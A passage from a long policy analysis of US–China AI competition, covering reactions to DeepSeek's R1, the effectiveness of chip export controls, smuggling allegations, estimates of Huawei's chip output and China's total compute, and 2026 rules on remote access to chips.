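In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, Huw Roberts attributes the sell-off to investors' fears that competitive models would need less computing power than they had assumed, and that American companies would face stiffer Chinese competition. The second fear was reasonable, but the first did not hold up. When something becomes cheaper to use, people often use so much more of it that total consumption rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon soon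 announced nearly 50% more spending on chips and data centres for 2025 than in the year before, according to Allen, and the price of renting H100s on Amazon's cloud went up.

### The first reactions

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and ally of Trump, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January, a phrase that caught on. Trump said the next day that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. On 28 January David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

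Members of Congress were less sure what had happened. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quoted Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" His staff could have easily checked by downloading R1 and trying it. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, said somebody had suggested to him that "China may be lying", but he also called the open model "good news", since American companies could build on it if it was genuine. Another Republican, Mike Rounds, thought the United States was "on the right track". Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed President Biden's AI policies for holding America back.

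Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, discussed DeepSeek at his confirmation hearing on 29 January. "They stole things, they broke in," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025) also quotes him as saying that DeepSeek ran on Nvidia chips "which they bought tons of", and that the Chinese had "found their ways around it".

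Lutnick was conflating several accusations. Buying H800s was legal until October 2023, evading the controls was a crime, and breaking in would have been a separate crime. The public evidence, then and later, concerned chips and the misuse of OpenAI's services. Lutnick used the charge to argue that export controls needed to be backed by tariffs. At the same hearing John Curtis, a Utah Republican, called the model "TikTok on steroids" and doubted that China had developed it on its own merits, according to his office.

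Most of the argument that followed was about four claims, some of which can be true together: that China had caught up, that the export controls had failed, that the controls had not yet taken effect, and that DeepSeek was lying about its results or its chips.

### Had China caught up?

R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and on some coding tests, four months after OpenAI first showed a reasoning model. But OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so the public already knew that a stronger American model existed. Michael Horowitz, one of the experts Froman consulted, said American companies were still in the lead but that being first might be worth less than people had assumed.

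Amodei argued that the gap looked so small because training models to reason was new, and spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. For a short time, any company with a good base model could therefore produce a good reasoning model. He expected the gaps between companies to widen again once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this stage. If he was right, China looked unusually close to the United States in January 2025. The argument suited Anthropic, but others could check his prediction. In April 2026 government testers put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, a longer lag than R1's appeared to be but far short of a lasting separation.

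DeepSeek also suffered outages and suspended new sign-ups, which it blamed on cyberattacks. Allen thought a shortage of chips was far more likely, and pointed out that OpenAI was serving 400 million people a week. DeepSeek had nearly caught up in the quality of one kind of model, but could serve far fewer people.

### Had the export controls failed?

On 29 January, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers with fewer chips were learning to use them better. Marina Zhang, a scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, told NPR that the chip blockade had not succeeded so far.

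Allen made three arguments in reply. First, every leading laboratory was already trying to become more efficient, and DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had been obsessed with speeding up its computers before the controls existed, because even nanoseconds can matter in automated trading. Second, critics should have asked how good Chinese models would be if China could buy chips freely. He thought China might already be ahead in that case. Third, Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it didn't sell in China went to another customer, usually an American one. Larry Ellison of Oracle described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk had begged Nvidia's chief executive for more chips.

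The scarcity argument is the best of these, though it holds only while chips are scarce. Critics of the controls tended to leave it out. The right comparison is with a China that faced no restrictions, but nobody can observe that, so Allen's answer is a guess. His point about efficiency is only partly convincing because DeepSeek's engineers clearly did some of their work to get around the H800's slow connections, as he acknowledges.

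Liang had said in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but he said this six months before the shock, when few people in Washington were paying attention to him. His statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls had helped DeepSeek.

Whether the controls failed depends on what officials meant them to do. Amodei wrote that he didn't believe they were ever designed to stop China getting "a few tens of thousands of chips". Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion, so he thought the test was whether China could get millions. Allen's government sources remembered a more ambitious aim. The officials who wrote the October 2022 rule expected it to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. China instead got the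 H800, which was close to the best chip in the world. The first rule therefore failed by its designers' own expectations, and Amodei was judging it by a more forgiving standard.

### Controls that had not yet taken effect

Officials had misunderstood how Nvidia makes chips, and assumed it would need years to design a new one for China that calculated quickly but communicated slowly. Nvidia builds spare sections into its chips so that it can switch off a faulty one after manufacture by blowing a tiny electrical fuse. According to Allen's industry sources, it used the same fuses to slow down the A100's connections and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

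Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, two months after issuing the rule. It didn't fix the rule until October 2023. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to the end of that month, though this included chips that have little to do with AI. Allen called what followed the "lagging impact" of a flawed first attempt. Roberts agreed that the controls might not have had time to hurt.

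This reading fitted the evidence of early 2025 best, and it didn't depend on assuming anything secret. DeepSeek had named the H800 in its paper, Nvidia had sold it legally, and V3's design made sense for a company that owned many of these chips.

The same people usually also predicted, with much less evidence, that the controls would start to hurt as American companies built clusters ten or a hundred times larger. Antonia Hmaidi, of the German institute MERICS, told NPR she didn't see how DeepSeek could get a significantly better model from its current methods without more computing power. No evidence available in January 2025 could settle this, and supporters of the controls could repeat the prediction after every strong Chinese release. Some also tied it to weaker claims. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* warned that easing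 the rules would be perfectly timed for "China's big push to AGI", though there was little evidence of such a push.

### Fabrication and smuggling

The suspicion that DeepSeek had invented its results was the first to be discredited. Some commentators had called R1 a propaganda operation. By early March, American university researchers had reproduced some of the results in DeepSeek's papers, and American companies were adapting its methods, according to Allen.

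Smuggling was a more serious possibility. Nvidia has never been able to sell the H100 legally in China, so if DeepSeek had trained on H100s, it would have had strong reason to hide it. Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, and buyers had little need to smuggle chips while they could get the A800 and H800 legally. His industry sources said smuggling was well under way by early 2024. Journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in completed deals.

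The smuggling of AI chips into China was well documented by January 2025, but the claim that DeepSeek had benefited from it rested mainly on SemiAnalysis's anonymous sources, who said the company had 10,000 H100s. Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in the matter, said DeepSeek had complied fully with the export controls.

Amodei, like Alexandr Wang, had said in interviews that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s, but in his essay he corrected this to a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. He argued that the mixture showed the export controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. That inference is fair if SemiAnalysis's breakdown of the chips was right.

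### Was the timing planned?

In the days before the Lunar New Year, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they claimed could match o1. Yasir Atalan, a data fellow at CSIS, wrote in its *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that these releases were "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours tighter controls, wrote in *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025) that the timing of DeepSeek's release, in Trump's first week in office, "appears to be a calculated move" to shake confidence in American leadership.

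Neither offered any evidence except the dates. Competing companies often hurry to release products before a long holiday without being told to. DeepSeek had also previewed R1 in November, so a full release within a few months was to be expected. Inauguration day was a poor time to try to alarm Americans, who were following other news and ignored R1 for a week.

Liang's meeting with the premier shows that Beijing had noticed DeepSeek, probably because of V3, but advising on a work report doesn't imply taking orders about product launches. Radio Free Asia also inferred support "at the highest level" from High-Flyer's official status as a high-tech enterprise, which brings tax breaks, but hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have that status.

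There is better evidence that the state helped publicize the releases. The research firm Graphika found that social media accounts affiliated with China promoted R1 after it came out. Showing that the government arranged the releases would require evidence that it instructed the laboratories, or that one of them held back a finished model to wait for the others.

### What Sputnik has to do with it

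The Sputnik comparison describes the American reaction well. In October 1957, too, a rival did something impressive in public, and many Americans quickly concluded that their country had fallen behind. The United States put its own satellite into orbit less than four months later. In December, between the two launches, US intelligence made its worst overestimate of Soviet missiles, so the comparison also serves as a warning about estimates made in a panic. The people who used it in 2025 mostly did so to argue that the United States should move faster.

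Sputnik and DeepSeek's R1 have much less in common as technology. Sputnik owed little to American work, as Atalan points out, while DeepSeek trained its models on American chips and built on published American research. The rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and R1 posed no comparable new danger. The Soviet Union kept its rocket secret, whereas DeepSeek released its weights and explained its methods. Allen told NPR that the United States can copy China's advantages but China cannot copy American ones.

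Roberts described two developments that would better deserve to be called a Sputnik moment. Chinese companies might use cheap models so effectively across the economy that China pulled ahead in productivity. Alternatively, Chinese scientists might succeed with a different route to advanced AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American companies spent everything on scale. He admitted that Americans would notice the first development only slowly, which weakens the comparison with Sputnik.

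### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

The fullest response from Congress was the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), released jointly on 16 April by the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. *DeepSeek Unmasked* calls DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". An unnamed American AI executive, quoted above that statement, puts the US lead at "closer to three months" than to 18. Both figures fall outside the measured range of four to 14 months. CyberScoop noted that the committee endorsed several claims that others had already made. The committee itself added mostly Chinese corporate filings and what American AI companies had told it about distillation.

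| Subject | What the committee could document | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The app sends users' chats, device details and typing patterns to China | The app is a channel for Chinese intelligence |
| Censorship | The chatbot refuses or slants answers on sensitive subjects | Beijing is trying to control information worldwide |
| State links | DeepSeek operates in a subsidised technology district | DeepSeek has significant ties to state interests |
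| Chips | DeepSeek uses Nvidia chips | It joined a coordinated effort to import banned ones |

The evidence about data was the strongest. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores data in China, where the law can compel companies to hand it over. The security firm Feroot found code in DeepSeek's login page that linked it to China Mobile, a state-owned company that American regulators had barred from the US market in 2019. Other researchers found that the app sent much of its data without proper encryption.

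The House Select Committee on the CCP conceded in its report that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", but a few paragraphs later called it "evident" that the app was a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. In their press releases, both parties said that DeepSeek "covertly funnels" data to the Communist Party, although according to the report DeepSeek sends the data to China "by its own admission". None of this affects someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on a private machine.

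The committee said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The figure came from Promptfoo, a company that tests AI models, which counted 1,156 censored questions. Promptfoo chose the questions because they were sensitive, so the figure is of little use for judging how DeepSeek handles ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet. The censorship is real, and Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Those rules also weaken the committee's claim of a "calculated effort" to control global information, because a company trying only to comply with them at home would have built much the same chatbot. The effect on an American user may be the same. In June 2026, CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, found that Chinese models were becoming more ideologically aligned with the Party with every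 new release.

The committee's passage on state links is the weakest. The filings show that Liang controls DeepSeek through a partnership that owns 99% of it. The research firm Exovera (2025) had already compiled this from registration data by the end of January. The committee added that DeepSeek is based in a state-subsidised "innovation corridor" guided by "Xi Jinping Thought", and that one of Liang's university teachers had done research on drone swarms. Some of this came from *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation. By these standards, a great many technology companies in Hangzhou would count as tied to the state. The committee's better argument was that China's intelligence law lets Beijing demand a company's help whether or not the company has such ties.

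The committee relied on SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 chips: 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. It described tens of thousands of these as "currently restricted from export", but many had been legal to export earlier. High-Flyer had its A100s by mid-2022, before the controls. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and the H20 freely until the week the report came out. If the estimate is right, only the H100s, a sixth of the total, must have reached DeepSeek illegally, although smugglers could have supplied some of the others.

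The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Its footnote cites a Reuters story, but according to the headline, the charge was fraud and the media had linked the case to Nvidia chips. In another of its sources, a Singaporean minister said only that the servers "may" contain the chips. The committee had better support for its observation that Nvidia billed far more sales to Singapore than it shipped there. But companies often pay through a Singapore office for goods they want delivered elsewhere, so smuggling could account for some of the difference, but the figures don't show how much.

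The House Select Committee on the CCP's report said that DeepSeek "reportedly" uses restricted chips. Nine days later, the committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), told readers the report had revealed that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies. The newsletter also said DeepSeek had "links to the Chinese military" because military institutes had used its tools. This is poor evidence of a link, since anyone can use an open-weight model. Both documents asked for stricter controls, and the newsletter exaggerated the more careful report in a way that helped the committee's case for them.

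Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had also written to Nvidia to demand its records. In a later letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP said the records showed the extent of Nvidia's support and how it had let DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1". Such help may have been unwise, but it is different from smuggling.

### Bans, bills and the H20

Governments first acted on the data problem. Within weeks Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked the app or barred it from government devices, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. In Congress, Darin LaHood, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced a bill in February to bar it from federal devices. These modest measures targeted the best-documented risk and made sense whichever of the four readings was correct.

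Other proposals went much further. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill on 29 January that would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology and American research cooperation with China on AI. The Select Committee wanted the federal government to stop buying any AI model of Chinese origin, including models that send no data to China. It also recommended rewards for people who report smuggling, location trackers on some exported chips, and monitoring of Chinese progress towards AGI. In the same recommendations, it called DeepSeek a warning that China could still innovate rapidly "despite U.S. efforts to stop them", although it had just accused the company of copying.

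The most consequential step was to require a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The H20 is best at running models, and reasoning models like R1 need a lot of computing power to run because they write such long answers, so DeepSeek's success had made the chip more valuable to China. Amodei had called for a ban in January. Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement on 15 April, the day before the committee published its own recommendation to restrict the chip, and said it expected to lose $5.5 billion (Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). The administration reversed itself in July.

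## 2025 to 2026: estimates of China's chips and computing power

The case for withholding the H20 depended partly on how many AI chips China could get without Nvidia. Huawei was China's leading designer of AI chips. In June 2025, two months into the ban, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the company would have the capacity to make "at or below 200,000" of its Ascend chips that year, according to the news story *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Two days earlier, David Sacks had said China was only three to six months behind the United States in AI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was also telling Americans that China was close behind.

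A country can be months behind in models and years behind in chips, so all three men could have been right. Checking their claims requires chip counts, which makers and owners mostly keep private.

### From wafers to finished chips

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit, called dies, on a round wafer of silicon, and some of the dies don't work. The share that does is the yield. A factory's output of finished chips is therefore

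$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{wafers} \times \text{dies per wafer} \times \text{yield}}{\text{dies per chip}}$$

Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer has room for roughly 80 such dies. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If SMIC gave Huawei 5% of that capacity, or 27,000 wafers a year, and half the dies worked, Huawei would get about 1.1 million good dies, enough for 540,000 chips. Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips would imply a yield below 20%, or an even smaller share of SMIC's wafers.

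SMIC could give Huawei far more than 5%, and SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC's whole advanced capacity could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. The useful ceiling on Huawei's output therefore comes from memory rather than wafers. A powerful AI chip normally needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States has restricted since December 2024 and which Chinese companies have only begun to make in quantity. Before the restrictions, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascends, according to Epoch AI.

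Epoch AI therefore estimated Huawei's output for 2026 by asking where the memory would come from:

| Ascend chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

Epoch AI notes that the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship. The match offers limited reassurance, because half of the estimate, the 750,000, comes from another press report about Huawei's plans. Epoch AI considered those plans feasible given the supply of memory.

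Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which would average $8,000 per chip if it sold 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. The 950PR is presumably cheaper, and Huawei may keep some chips for its own cloud business, but the low average is still a reason to treat 1.5 million as a generous estimate.

Even if the estimate is right, the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to produce 5.9 million. But Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's total compute would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, with an upper bound of 6%. People can therefore make Huawei look strong or weak by choosing which figure to quote.

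### Adding up China's compute

Besides using Huawei's chips, Chinese companies have bought American chips legally, obtained smuggled ones and rented chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips from all these sources. It converts them into "H100 equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought before the ban count as 224,000.

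| Source | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range | Distance from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 175,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | 1,151,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 540,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 3.0 million |

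The four estimates rest on very different evidence. The figure for legal sales comes mostly from public companies' accounts. For chips rented abroad, ChinaTalk added up known data centres, chiefly a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle built with ByteDance, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The estimate for smuggling in 2025 comes from a computer simulation that drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs to produce a range of results. News of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the central estimate for that year by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

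Of the four assumptions, the one about rented chips changes the total most. Going from its low to its high figure adds 1.2 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than the same change adds for smuggling and over twice as much as it adds for Chinese production, which gets most of the attention in Washington.

The choice of unit matters even more. ChinaTalk concedes that the H20, though poor at training, is arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users. An analyst estimating how many users China can serve might count each H20 as one H100, which alone would add almost 1.3 million to the total. The ranges in the table don't include this choice because it depends on what the analyst wants to measure, which evidence about chips can't settle.

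ChinaTalk's overall range is probably too wide for its stated 90% confidence. It runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high figures, but four independent estimates are unlikely to all err in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would narrow to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

A companion article also arrived at about 2.8 million by working backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials were counting 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many if they were counting 8-bit. The 16-bit figure would be close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

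About two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's total comes from chips that American companies designed. That is why Chinese companies have access to more than an eighth of the world's compute even though the chips Huawei makes in a year provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's.

### Who was right about Huawei

Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times Kessler's maximum. ChinaTalk's count of Huawei chips uses Epoch AI's data, so it isn't independent support. Even at the time, there were signs that Kessler's figure was low. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had cited reports that Huawei was aiming for 400,000.

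Engineers who took apart the 910C found dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and used much of its stock in 2025. The best defence of Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips is that by "capacity" he may have meant only chips made from Chinese parts, in which case he may have been close. But a member of Congress who heard that figure would have wanted to know how many chips China was about to have, including those built around stockpiled dies, which work just as well.

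The low number made the export controls run by Kessler's department look effective. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) presented it that way in its headline. But Kessler also told the subcommittee that China was "catching up quickly" and warned against a false sense of security, which suggests he was not only trying to advertise his success.

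Sacks's estimate of three to six months was reasonable for the best Chinese models, if a little optimistic about China, but it would have been badly wrong for chips. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026 has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huang's talk of a close rival is also wrong if applied to individual chips, and he had a commercial interest in the matter. His claim is more defensible if he meant whole systems. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them, 384 in its CloudMatrix system against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best.

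The Council on Foreign Relations took the opposite view to Huang's, arguing that Huawei couldn't catch Nvidia. It cited DeepSeek researchers who had found Huawei's 910C to be 60% as good as Nvidia's H100. The evidence on chips has so far been closer to the Council's view. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, though this forecast relies on the companies' published plans, which either could miss.

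The size of the gap also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 when both use 4-bit numbers. At full precision, it takes only 4.5 to 5.1 chips of the 950 series to match one of Nvidia's Blackwells, the generation that includes the B300, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has used a ratio of four. Epoch AI thinks the 950DT may equal the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters a great deal when running models.

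Software widens the gap further. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### The same weakness, for and against sales

The administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, a month after Kessler's testimony. If all 200,000 Ascends in his estimate were 910Cs, they would have provided about as much computing power as 154,000 H100s. China had been buying H20s at a rate of about 150,000 H100 equivalents a year, so resuming those sales could have doubled its supply from Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei was instead making 800,000 chips, the H20s would have added between 25% and 55%, depending on the mix of Ascends. The case for keeping the ban was therefore strongest under the official estimate.

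More was at stake with the H200, because it matches the H100 in processing power and has faster memory. After Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that Nvidia's designs and TSMC's factories had produced "a substantial U.S. lead". Committee members wanted to protect that lead by withholding chips. Their evidence included a June Reuters report in which Huawei's chief executive said Americans were exaggerating his company's achievements.

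Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that selling Nvidia H200 chips to China was a "wrong path" and would "supercharge" the country's military modernisation. Other witnesses and lawmakers there also wanted the decision to allow the sales reversed, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House's top technology adviser defended the decision in the administration's first public testimony on the new policy.

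Sales were slow to start, and the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China came only in July, at another House hearing, according to Legis1. The effect on China's computing power depends on how many are shipped. A few thousand would make almost no difference, but about 880,000 would equal all the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Nvidia could supply that many with roughly 15% of the chips it makes in a year.

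Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China can argue from either a high or a low estimate of Huawei's output. If Huawei makes a lot of chips, withholding Nvidia's achieves little, and if it makes few, Chinese companies still need American chips, so sales can keep them dependent on the United States. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds attribute the dependence argument to Huang and other technology figures, who also say that tighter controls would only speed up Chinese self-reliance. Opponents of sales reply that if Huawei makes few chips, Nvidia's would fill a gap that China can't fill itself.

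By 2026 most people on both sides accepted that Huawei was behind. It was harder to tell whether selling Nvidia chips to China would slow Huawei down, but in the short run it probably wouldn't. Memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, and as long as it can sell all of them, a competitor's sales don't reduce its production.

The long-term argument for sales is stronger. Nvidia's software improved because leading laboratories kept using it and reporting its faults, and Epoch AI thinks export controls could give Huawei the same help by pushing Chinese laboratories to use its Ascend chips. Selling them Nvidia chips would weaken that effect. But the Chinese government wants its companies to stop relying on American chips, so it might limit purchases just when they began to hurt Huawei. Huang said that Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero", which suggests that American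 permission was not the only obstacle.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to run out of foreign HBM in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its compute could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is a low estimate because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory and make up half of the 2026 total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI calls implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's compute in 2028.

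In June 2026, a member of Congress proposed an amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), that would have required the government to assess Chinese memory factories, including how many layers they could stack.

### Chips abroad

American export controls long covered shipping chips but not renting time on them. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's central estimates already put the share at 36%. Neither estimate can be checked properly, because the big American cloud companies wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

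ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. One of its readers convincingly objected that during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside a data centre, so it hardly matters that the engineers are in Beijing. The reader considered Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad a bigger obstacle.

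Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, which was not in itself forbidden. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month.

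The department did not put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay. Goujon and Reynolds cite reports that the department paused its inquiry after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel. Trump suggested instead that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. Neither explanation has been proven, and the blacklisting does not mean that a court has found Megaspeed guilty of anything.

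Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a November post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. If he is right, the companies may have used smuggled chips, but they could also have rented them legally abroad. Reuters found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips, according to the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα's *Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia για οπλικά συστήματα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). This is better evidence that banned chips reach China, but the projects' value doesn't show how many chips they use.

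On 16 November the Commerce Department closed much of the rental loophole. Its new rule, due to take effect three days later, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide (12 million on the department's processing scale). A large training cluster has tens of thousands of such chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence in most cases, unless the user is an American company that files monthly reports.

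How much compute China loses will depend on how the department applies the rule. The department will consider applications case by case and hasn't promised to refuse them. The rule also exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos people see. A company that runs both a video app and an AI laboratory would have an incentive to say that as much of its computing as possible was for recommendations.

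EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the department didn't publish an estimate of how much computing power was at issue. The rule may eventually lead to one, since exporters must now keep records of who owns the data centres' customers. ChinaTalk had called for this kind of record-keeping because rented chips were the weakest part of its count.

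### What stricter controls could change

Two days after the department released the rule, USCC published its annual report. The commission's vice chair was now Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI Manhattan Project two years earlier. The commissioners reported that the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon still trailed the American companies Nvidia and AMD. They found that China had made some progress but still faced serious constraints in processors, memory, chipmaking machines and software. They judged that the gap in available computing power remained significant, mainly because of export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

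These findings fit the independent estimates well. The commissioners' main claim was that the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia's best chips for weapons and command systems because Chinese alternatives are worse. That claim is plausible for the same reason, but it does not show how many chips the military has obtained. A few hundred might be enough to design a weapon and would be a very small share of the national total.

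To see what American policy could still change, Goujon and Reynolds compared all the AI compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms, and projected the ratio to 2030 under two policies. In one, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers. In the other, Washington stops H200 sales and enforces its rules against smuggling and renting.

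| US compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement appears to help far more if Chinese chipmaking stays weak. It raises the American advantage from 5 times to 17 times in that case, but only from 3 times to 5 times if Chinese production takes off. People who argue for tighter controls on the grounds that Huawei has nearly caught up are therefore relying on the scenario in which controls seem to help least.

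Much of that contrast comes from using multiples. Strict enforcement cuts China's compute from 20% of the American total to about 6% with slow growth, and from 33% to 20% with fast growth. The reduction is about 13 or 14 percentage points either way, because the controls remove a similar quantity of American chips. With slow growth, those chips are most of what China has. With fast growth, China would have as much compute under strict enforcement as it would have had with slow growth and no strict enforcement.

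Goujon and Reynolds think that fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably leave Washington somewhere between the two policies.

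## 2025 to 2026: government tests of Chinese models and the dispute over the size of the gap

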